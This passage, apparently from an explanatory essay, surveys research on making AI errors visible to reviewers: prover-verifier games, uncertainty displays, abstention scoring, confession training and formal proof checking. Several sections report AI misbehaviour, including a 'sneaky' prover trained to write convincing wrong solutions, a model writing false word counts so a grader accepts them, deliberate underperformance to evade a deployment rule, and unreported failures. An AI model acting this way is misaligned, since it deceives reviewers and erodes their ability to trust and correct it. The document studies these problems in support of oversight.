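The main human test used solutions from the prover in its helpful role and from the comparison models. Seventy-five people made 15,983 judgements on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Over successive rounds of training, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they were about as accurate on these as on the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. Kirchner and colleagues plot the accuracy for each round but don't state the percentages.

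The solutions also became more orderly. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The original model gave the answer in two short steps. After five rounds of training, it stated each person's age, repeated the relevant fact from the problem and then did the multiplication, so a reader can check each line without remembering the problem.

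Readers' accuracy on solutions from the sneaky role fell from round to round but stayed fairly high. Kirchner and colleagues describe the study, a small pilot, as potentially flawed. Ten people had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice may have made the measured decline smaller than the true one, and fatigue or boredom may have made it larger.

GPT-4's grades for small portions of the sneaky solutions are better evidence that the flaws became subtler. The average grade rose over the rounds while the worst portion's grade stayed very low, so the errors had shrunk to one bad step in an otherwise sound solution.

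The problem about Shawna's father shows the change. In round 1, the sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. The round 3 solution did all its multiplications correctly, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader can catch the first error by looking at one line, but catching the second requires comparing the line with the problem, much as Shafto's proofreaders had to put several words together to notice that a sentence was false.

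But some of the later flaws were still odd. One solution from round 3, which the verifier had scored highly, counted the days from November to February and stated that November has 11 days. The small verifier evidently misses some of the same errors that people miss, but also some that most people would notice.

### Convincing with and without the truth

The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model and had to convince the same verifier, but the reward favoured right answers from the helpful prover and wrong answers from the sneaky one. Human readers became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. This fits the difference Wen and colleagues found between training for approval and training for correctness.

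The scheme that rewarded only the verifier's score falls between the two roles. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were right. With enough training, then, the prover got a higher reward for wrong solutions that exploited the verifier than for right ones. Human accuracy didn't change significantly over the three rounds tested, but those data come from the same flawed pilot. Correctness still affected the rewards indirectly, because the researchers retrained the verifier on correctly labelled solutions after each round.

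The sneaky role rewards only plausible failure, since a model earns the full reward for a convincing wrong answer and nothing for a right one. Schneier and Sanders proposed something much milder, but on problems that a model can't solve, partial credit for plausibility favours the same wrong answers, even without an instruction to deceive. If a small model judged plausibility, it might even give credit to solutions with obvious errors, such as one in which November has 11 days.

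### The helpful model's remaining errors

A developer would release the helpful model, not the sneaky one, so the helpful model's unintended errors matter most to a reviewer. Half of the helpful solutions in the main test were wrong, so the test included such errors. But Kirchner and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for right and wrong solutions together, which can hide a change in how often reviewers catch the wrong ones.

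Suppose that before training, readers accept 80% of correct solutions and catch 70% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, the readers' accuracy is 75%. After training, all the solutions are tidier, and readers accept 95% of the correct ones but catch only 65% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 80%, even though they now miss 35% of the wrong solutions instead of 30%.

There are reasons to hope this didn't happen. The helpful reward penalised convincing errors, and in later rounds the verifier became better at picking a right solution from an equal mix of right and wrong ones. But the helpful and sneaky roles shared one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the model that gives helpful answers has also practised writing subtle flaws. By the last round, a very small classifier could hardly tell which role had written a solution. Counting the judgements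 already collected separately for right and wrong solutions would settle the question.

The test also left out about a third of the problems in each round, because the 128 sampled solutions to each were either all right or all wrong. These may include problems that the model consistently misunderstands, and its errors on those may look especially convincing.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond short word problems. Reviewers might catch nearly all the sneaky flaws in those if they had an hour and a calculator, but fewer in a long legal argument. The method needs problems with known answers, at least for training, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one set of them. They add that some correct judgements are hard to justify in words. For example, people can easily recognise a face but struggle to explain how they know whose it is.

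### What legibility costs

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for right answers.

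At those accuracies, the legible model gives twice as many wrong answers as the other model. Fewer of its wrong answers get past a reviewer only if the reviewer misses them less than half as often. The table shows the results per 1,000 problems if readers misjudge 25% of legible solutions and 45% of the others, whether the solutions are right or wrong. The two rates are invented, but the second is nearly twice the first, similar to the difference OpenAI reports.

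| | Legible, 60% accurate | Hard to read, 80% accurate | Legible, 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Right solutions rejected | 150 | 360 | 200 |

With a tax of 20 points, legibility mainly prevents correct solutions from being rejected and doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. Without the tax, it would cut that number almost in half. The case for this kind of training therefore depends heavily on whether the tax can be reduced.

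### Whether the tension persists in newer models

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks and rewarded it only for right answers.

Yu and colleagues measured how checkable a model's reasoning was by removing the answer and giving the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the second model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as self-contained. On 17 of the 40 tasks, training made the reasoning less self-contained, even though accuracy generally improved. On a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, for instance, the written steps shrank to a vague plan. The model often didn't need such reasoning, since training a model to answer immediately worked about as well on the tasks where the reasoning was least useful.

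*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 models whose reasoning is public. It gave weaker models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help slightly less (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, among the four most accurate, ranked first. The comparison used only problems that all the stronger models had solved, so it doesn't show how easily anyone could spot an error.

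People also find some of this reasoning hard to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate the clarity of explanations of answers to questions about dates and events. Reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 got the lowest ratings, averaging about 3.4 out of 5, while step-by-step explanations generated by a simple program mostly got more than 4.5. Yet three of four smaller models learned most from the R1 reasoning. The participants didn't look for errors in the reasoning.

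In the most extreme reports, the reasoning is barely language. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* describes R1 and two other models mixing nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent final answer. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* ran the same code through a different hosting provider and had trouble reproducing the result for R1, so some of the garbling may have come from how the model was hosted.

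### Attempts to remove the tax

Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had overstated the legibility tax by making the prover solve each problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to make its working readable.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for accuracy, then left it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier, keeping the same answers. They also trained a sneaky translator to argue for wrong answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3% accuracy.

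The tax had almost disappeared, but the comparison favored the new method because the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain part of the ordinary prover's poor score. They also didn't test human readers, and observed only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

The question of honest errors comes up again with the translator, because it had to keep the solver's answers and 43% of them were wrong. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward for making even these wrong answers convincing, as the sneaky translator does, which gives it a direct incentive to disguise the solver's mistakes. The reward used in training reverses this by penalising wrong answers that are more convincing than average.

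Yu and colleagues trained a single model and added a reward for self-contained reasoning to the reward for right answers. The reasoning improved, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the reward for right answers alone. Repeating the question could have raised the reasoning score, but the improvement remained when they removed passages that did only that. However, the second reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. With the weights they preferred, a right answer with self-contained reasoning earns 2 points. A wrong answer with self-contained reasoning earns 1, the same as a right answer without it.

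A simpler reward targets only the language. R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, so its developers rewarded it for sticking to one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, in a test on a smaller model, results with this reward were similar in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. The output became more readable, but readers can still miss an error in a solution that is easy to read.

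## Ways to make failures visible

A reader still has to find the error in a solution, however readable it is. Another approach is to build systems whose failures attract attention. Engineers were already debating this in the early 1980s, when computers largely ran factories and aircraft while people monitored them.

### Faults that a machine hides by coping with them

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She criticized a well-known list of things that people do better than machines, which included "graceful degradation", the human habit of getting gradually worse under strain instead of stopping. Bainbridge thought engineers should not copy this habit, because it makes a failure hard for the person in charge to notice.

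Sudden breakdowns are fairly easy to spot, but gradual faults are harder because a controller can hide them. Suppose a fault heats a tank by one degree a minute, an operator notices a rise of five degrees, and the cooling system can offset up to 20 degrees. Without automatic cooling, the operator notices after five minutes. With it, the temperature stays on target for 20 minutes, until the cooling reaches its limit, and the operator notices after 25. Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system also monitor the variables for unusual movement. An alarm on the cooling effort could go off after five minutes, 15 minutes before the cooling reaches its limit.

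*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a 1985 incident in which the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

Norman blamed the lack of feedback rather than automation itself. If the captain had handed the controls to the first officer, the first officer would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more. The autopilot's corrections turned the control wheel in the cockpit, but this was easy to overlook. On another flight, an autopilot compensated for a fuel leak, and the pilots noticed the tilted wheel only after the second officer pointed out an odd fuel reading. When Norman and others replayed the leak in a simulator, the second officer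 missed the tilted wheel again, although he had read the accident report.

In one of Norman's cases, which involved no automation, a commuter plane crashed in 1979 on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out that the plane was too low and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied. A system that never comments on its work creates the same problem, because people can't tell from its silence that something has gone wrong.

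Norman therefore wanted machines that talk about their work as a good crew member does. This is compatible with Bainbridge's rule, because a machine can report problems in a humanlike way without failing in a humanlike way. But Norman conceded that nobody yet knew how to build such a machine. Existing systems gave either too little information or constant unwanted advice, and each instrument had its own alarm and threshold. Bainbridge had made the same complaint about control rooms, where too many flashing red lights confuse the operator.

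She also argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method is technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision can't find where the disagreement begins. Four decades later, Kirchner and colleagues measured how much performance a system loses under a similar requirement and called this loss the legibility tax.

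Language models can hide faults too. If a model has sales figures for 11 months and fills in the twelfth with a plausible estimate, the table looks complete, whereas a blank cell would make the failure obvious.

### A voice that marks the speaker

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed that all talking machines use a ring modulator, which combines the voice with a steady tone. The BBC used one in the 1960s for the Daleks' voices in *Doctor Who*. Schneier and Raghavan suggested a tone of 30 to 80 hertz at a strength of at least 20%. People would then recognise a machine within about a second, in any language, and still understand its words.

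If an AI had a robotic voice, listeners would know they were hearing a machine, but not which of its answers were wrong, because right and wrong answers would sound equally robotic. The voice might still help a little, since a caller who knows it belongs to a machine has less reason to take a relaxed, confident tone as a sign of competence. But a constant signal can only make listeners warier of everything. They would reject more answers, both wrong and right, without getting better at telling them apart.

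Schneier and Raghavan offered audio samples but no experiment. Several readers of Schneier's blog thought the samples sounded like a bad phone connection, and one with imperfect hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to understand.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting gives a reviewer more specific help by showing where to look. A language model produces text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, so an interface can shade the words that had a low probability.

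*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the others each saw one of three uncertainty displays.

| Display | What participants saw | Effect compared with no display |
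|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | A bar showing one uncertainty score | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Reasoning steps | A diagram of points for and against, each with a score | Less confidence in their own answers and fewer outside checks |
| Single words | Red shading, darker for less probable words | More agreement with the AI |

None of the displays reliably made participants' answers more accurate. The most detailed one made them agree with the AI more often, which isn't an improvement when half of its answers are wrong. Participants seem to have used the diagram of reasoning steps in place of some of the checking it should have prompted. They relied on the scores instead of looking things up.

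Better scores might have produced better results. Villavicencio and colleagues used common methods and deliberately didn't select answers for which the scores were good, because they wanted to reproduce what current systems do, including their overconfidence about wrong answers. Word probabilities also mix up doubts about facts with doubts about phrasing. An interface may shade a harmless word because the model gave "doctor" and "physician" middling probabilities, but leave a wrong dose unmarked because the model gave it a high one.

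When a tool highlights uncertain passages, the errors it misses may do more harm than the correct text it flags. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a tool for finding uncertain passages from a model's internal activity, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. Many detectors ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty, so a false claim that the model repeats every time gets the lowest uncertainty score.

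An invented example shows how this can cancel out the benefit. A report contains 100 errors, and a reader without highlights catches 50. A highlighter marks 40 of the errors, and the reader catches 80% of those, or 32. To reach 50 again, the reader must catch 18 of the 60 unmarked errors, or 30%. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, readers' median catch rate for cancers that the AI had failed to mark fell from 71% to 39%. If this reader's catch rate for unmarked errors fell by the same proportion, from 50% to about 27%, the reader would catch slightly fewer errors with the highlights than without them.

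Telling readers that unmarked text may be wrong could help, and so could wording warnings in the first person. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Scores that reward "I don't know"

When a model declines to answer, readers can easily see that it has failed. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, points out that most tests discourage models from declining. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. Since developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores, this grading affects what models learn to do.

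Kalai and colleagues proposed adding an instruction to each question, telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction t confident. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. One that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at anything above 67%.)

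To see how this affects a reviewer, suppose a model is given 1,000 questions and its estimated chance of answering each one correctly is exactly right. That chance is 95% on 600 questions, 60% on 200 and 20% on the other 200.

| | Answers every question | Declines below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 730 | 570 |
| Wrong answers | 270 | 30 |
| Questions declined | 0 | 400 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 73% | 57% |
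| Score with a 3-point penalty | −80 | 480 |

Declining to answer turns 240 wrong answers into visible gaps, but also removes 160 answers that would have been right. The more careful behaviour would therefore score 16 points lower on a test that counts only right answers.

This scoring also removes the incentive to guess that partial credit for plausibility creates. A safe, wrong answer loses 3 points however plausible it is, so the model scores higher by admitting that it doesn't know. Both methods need ground truth.

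In April 2026, *Nature* published an updated version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. When the question stated the scoring, the models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, the score a program would get by always answering "I don't know".

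They also tried a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice and declined to give an answer if it judged the two inconsistent. The table shows results when the scoring wasn't mentioned. The shares of wrong answers are differences between published scores, so rounding could put them off by a point.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
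| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers by 30 points and right answers by only 7. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still have rejected it for all four models. When the scoring was included in the questions, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Most of the remaining wrong answers are ones the model gave twice, so they include the consistent errors that repeated questioning can't expose.

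Not all later models became more cautious. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on the AA-Omniscience benchmark in April 2026, with a "hallucination rate" of 86%. If that rate means how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it didn't answer correctly, it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined about 6%.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how serious a mistake would be for them, so even a model that follows stated thresholds well may have to guess the right one in everyday use. Training on human ratings could also undo much of what the new scoring achieved. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered people's quality ratings more than factual errors did.

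### Separate reports of what went wrong

Declining suits short questions better than long tasks, where a model may do most of the work properly but take a shortcut somewhere. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for exposing such shortcuts. After answering, the model is prompted for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The answer's reward is kept separate, so admitting a violation never lowers it.

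OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences so that the grading program would accept them, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI says that in 4.4% of cases, averaged across tests designed to provoke violations, the model broke an instruction and did not report it. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unreported was higher. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model reported at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 evaluations. The article also breaks down the results of five hallucination tests.

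| | Reported a hallucination | Reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to 95.3%, so rates based on them are approximate. The model reported about 93% of its hallucinations, a higher share than human reviewers caught in most of the experiments described earlier. But it also reported a hallucination in about 21% of the cases where there wasn't one.

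False reports matter more when errors are rare. If the same rates held for a model that hallucinated in 1% of its answers, 1,000 answers would produce about 9 true reports and 205 false ones. Reviewers would soon learn to ignore the reports, as operators do with an oversensitive alarm. The rate of false reports may well be lower on ordinary questions, because OpenAI chose these tests to make models fail. That rate would need to be measured in ordinary use before anyone relied on the reports.

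### Why a model might report honestly

The reward model that scores confessions can be fooled, just like the one that scores answers. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest confessions should usually get more reward anyway, because they are easier to produce. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Rewarding the answer then favours tricking the tests. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how. If the confession scorer would accept a false denial half the time and accepts the honest account more often than that, the honest account gets more reward on average.

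OpenAI tested this by training a model's answers and confessions against the same weak scorer, which was bad at counting words. The answers got better at fooling the scorer, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all its violations.

The argument depends on how often the scorer would accept a false denial. A reader can check the confession "I wrote a false word count after each sentence" by counting the words. A report that an answer contains no errors is as hard to check as the answer itself. If the answer contains a plausible error that the scorer can't see, a denial earns the same reward as an honest report that a correct answer has no errors. Confession training therefore helps least with errors that are also hard for a reviewer to see, unless something other than the reward leads the model to report them.

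A model also can't report an error it doesn't recognise. Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had broken a rule deliberately. People also struggle to recognise mistakes in their own plans. A model that misreads a tax rule will apply its misreading consistently and then report that it followed the rule. Confessions could expose a good deal of cheating and still miss many honest mistakes that reviewers deal with every day.

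Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model more likely to report a failed objective instead of expressing uncertainty when it had misbehaved, but changed little when it hadn't. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the confessions seemed to get worse. In most of these cases, the model reported giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well.

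The researchers expect confessions to complement the monitoring of a model's written reasoning, not replace it. A confession answers a fixed set of questions, so it may leave out problems those questions don't cover. In their first comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though many of the tests concerned hidden influences on an answer rather than wrongdoing.

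*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the report from the answer more completely than confession training does. It trains the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't make the main model's answers worse. Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers.

### Whether the habit of reporting survives training

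*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, September 2026) examines what happens when training rewards success but not honesty about failure. The researchers used arithmetic puzzles in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They took a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that had already learned to admit failed attempts, and then rewarded it only for right answers. They repeated this training 20 times, changing only random choices such as the order of the puzzles.

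The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they reported ranged from 26% to 90%. On 600 failed puzzles, the model with the lowest reporting rate would have left 446 failures unreported, and the model with the highest would have left 58. A developer who compared only success rates would have missed this difference.

Even rounding could change the outcome. Feng and colleagues kept the random choices fixed and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly alters the last decimal places. Across six such versions, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating the same calculation gave an identical result.

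Feng and colleagues tested whether runs differ in how often they report failure because training that makes failed attempts less likely also discourages the words in them, including any admission of failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, protecting the admission from this effect raised the reporting rate by 19 percentage points on average. But follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs did not show that this protection reliably made the runs more alike, and differences remained even when the researchers removed the effect altogether. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the effect causes the variation. How clearly training specifies when a behaviour should occur seems to matter more, and rewarding only right answers leaves reporting unspecified. The researchers found the same instability with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", whose frequency varied from 0 to 90% when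 no rule governed it. When they trained models to use it only after a certain marker, 19 of 20 followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

Models did not report failure consistently even when they had evidence of it. They admitted failure more often and more consistently when the researchers inserted the paragraph break that usually came before an admission. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not further improve consistency. A model that doesn't report an error may therefore have recognised it, although the experiment can't show whether it did.

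Feng and colleagues reduced the variation between runs by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. The standard deviation of the reporting rate fell from 19 to 9 percentage points, but the model solved fewer puzzles. The average rate hardly changed, so the penalty preserved the model's existing reporting habit without strengthening it. The penalty worked better in a larger model with about 7 billion weights, where false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures and the model solved slightly more puzzles.

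These were small models on artificial tasks, and brief tests with two other model families did not show such large swings. The confessions method also avoids part of the problem by rewarding reports directly. But a direct reward can't bring back a behaviour that the model no longer produces, because there is nothing to reward. Developers who want a model to report its failures would therefore have to check that it still does so after each round of training, as they check its accuracy.

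### When nobody is watching

Even a conspicuous failure can go unnoticed if nobody is looking. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Automatic alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Artificially raising the number of failures doesn't solve it either, because operators would stop trusting the system.

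In *AI and the ironies of automation*, the software consultant Uwe Friedrichsen applies these points to people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). As agents make fewer errors, their supervisors have less to notice and become less vigilant, much as the low-prevalence effect would suggest. Friedrichsen adds that supervisors who no longer do the work lose the skill they need to spot and fix mistakes. Bainbridge had concluded that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

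Even a prompt and honest report can also come too late. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and immediately says so, the failure is visible, but the folder is already gone. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

Bainbridge's answer depended on how fast a failure develops. An operator can shut down a plant that can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong, but a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

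Bainbridge recommended that a system shut itself down when stopping is simple and cheap. An AI agent could likewise stop and ask before deleting a file or making a payment if its confidence fell below a set threshold. But some tasks are more like her example of an aircraft in flight, which the crew must stabilise because they can't switch it off. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave the staff with two incomplete copies.

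## Checks that do not depend on how an error looks

Schneier and Sanders's other suggestion was to build new checks for the mistakes that AI systems already make. A check that didn't depend on how an error looks would be as likely to catch a plausible error as an absurd one. Such checks now exist for some mathematical proofs and some properties of computer programs. Most other work depends on human or AI readers, and a second reader helps only by catching errors that the first misses.

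### A wrong sign in a proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an internal AI model reported progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

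Sign errors are very humanlike mistakes. Students and professors both make them, and a reader following the idea of a proof can easily miss one. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes as normal for research at this level.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. This is only weak evidence that manuscripts with code are more reliable, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. The better reason to trust the code is that Lean checks the proof.

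Without such code, someone has to read the proof, and even experts may not get far. One manuscript claims a faster method for multiplying very large numbers than most specialists had thought possible. The mathematician David Harvey, who had helped discover the previous fastest method, studied the manuscript for *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). He had not checked most of the details but thought the claimed speed was "plausible". That is a fair judgment from a partial reading, but such a reading could also miss a plausible error.

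### What Lean verifies

In Lean, mathematicians write both the statement of a theorem and its proof as computer code. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and results already proved. If a proof replaces x − (y − z) with x − y − z, Lean rejects it, however natural the slip. (With 5, 3 and 1, the first expression is 3 and the second is 1.)

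An AI system can therefore try many proofs without anyone reading the failures. For this reason, the cryptography company Succinct let Claude write proofs largely on its own, as it explains in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. The process also exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. Succinct had claimed that one of its protocols was "perfectly" zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about a secret. The protocol was only "statistically" zero-knowledge, meaning it could reveal a negligible amount. Succinct says the difference doesn't matter in practice, but a reader can easily miss this sort of error.

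Checking proofs in Lean comes close to the soundness that Kirchner and colleagues wanted from their small verifiers, but doesn't guarantee it, because Lean is software and has had a soundness bug. Training a model to produce accepted proofs would also reward it for exploiting any such bug it found.

### What people still have to read

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A version with "natural numbers" in place of "positive whole numbers" looks right but is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

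Someone would probably notice that mistake, because the statement is false and has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so there are no cases to prove, and Lean would accept a very short proof that establishes nothing about Fermat's equation.

The reviewer therefore only has to check the statement and its definitions instead of the whole proof, but can still miss a plausible error in them. The length of the statement and definitions varies greatly.

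| Result | Code that someone has to check by eye |
|---|---|
| A region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros | 9 lines |
| The classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
| The Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

The nine-line statement that Leech and colleagues describe is short because it uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. The other two need definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. An AI system wrote those definitions for the classification, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

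According to Xena, the best evidence that the classification's definitions are right is that a proof exists. This makes sense for a theorem that lists every group of a certain kind, since a wrong definition would probably make the list wrong and the proof impossible. A proof would be poor evidence of correct definitions if the statement might have become trivial by accident.

The code can also prove less than the paper does. OpenAI supplied Lean code for about 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might trust it for the wrong reason, much as people trust a confident tone.

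A November post on Xena said that nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on OpenAI's collection, though there was no reason to expect failures. Some tests also need an unusually powerful computer. The post reports that compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Proofs about software

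Programmers usually look for crashes by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing can find a crash but can't show that none remains. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how a team working with the company Theorem had Claude turn such tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's 2026 headline, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

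EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* describes proofs that 239 test programs will each finish normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system, so a real machine that differs from the model could behave differently.

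A program can also run without crashing and still give the wrong answer, for example by charging tax before a discount when the law requires charging it after. Programmers call this a logic bug, a violation of a rule that the software should follow but that often nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

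Logic bugs resemble the mistaken plans that people struggle to notice in their own work, while many crashes come from slips. Proofs like those Anthropic produced therefore eliminate one of these kinds of error but do not affect the other.

Someone can write the missing rules and prove that the program follows them. But if the same model writes both the program and the rules, it may misread the tax law the same way both times, and the proof will still succeed. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, discuss a less extreme version of this problem in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). An Anthropic engineer had asked a Claude model to formalise some of the company's code, and the work led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to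 produce, they say, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the incomplete Lean code for OpenAI's papers supports it.

Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives examples of the strength and the weakness of proofs. The company is verifying the software behind a blockchain, and a proof about the code itself exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. But a proof about a simplified design can miss a bug if the finished code departs from that design.

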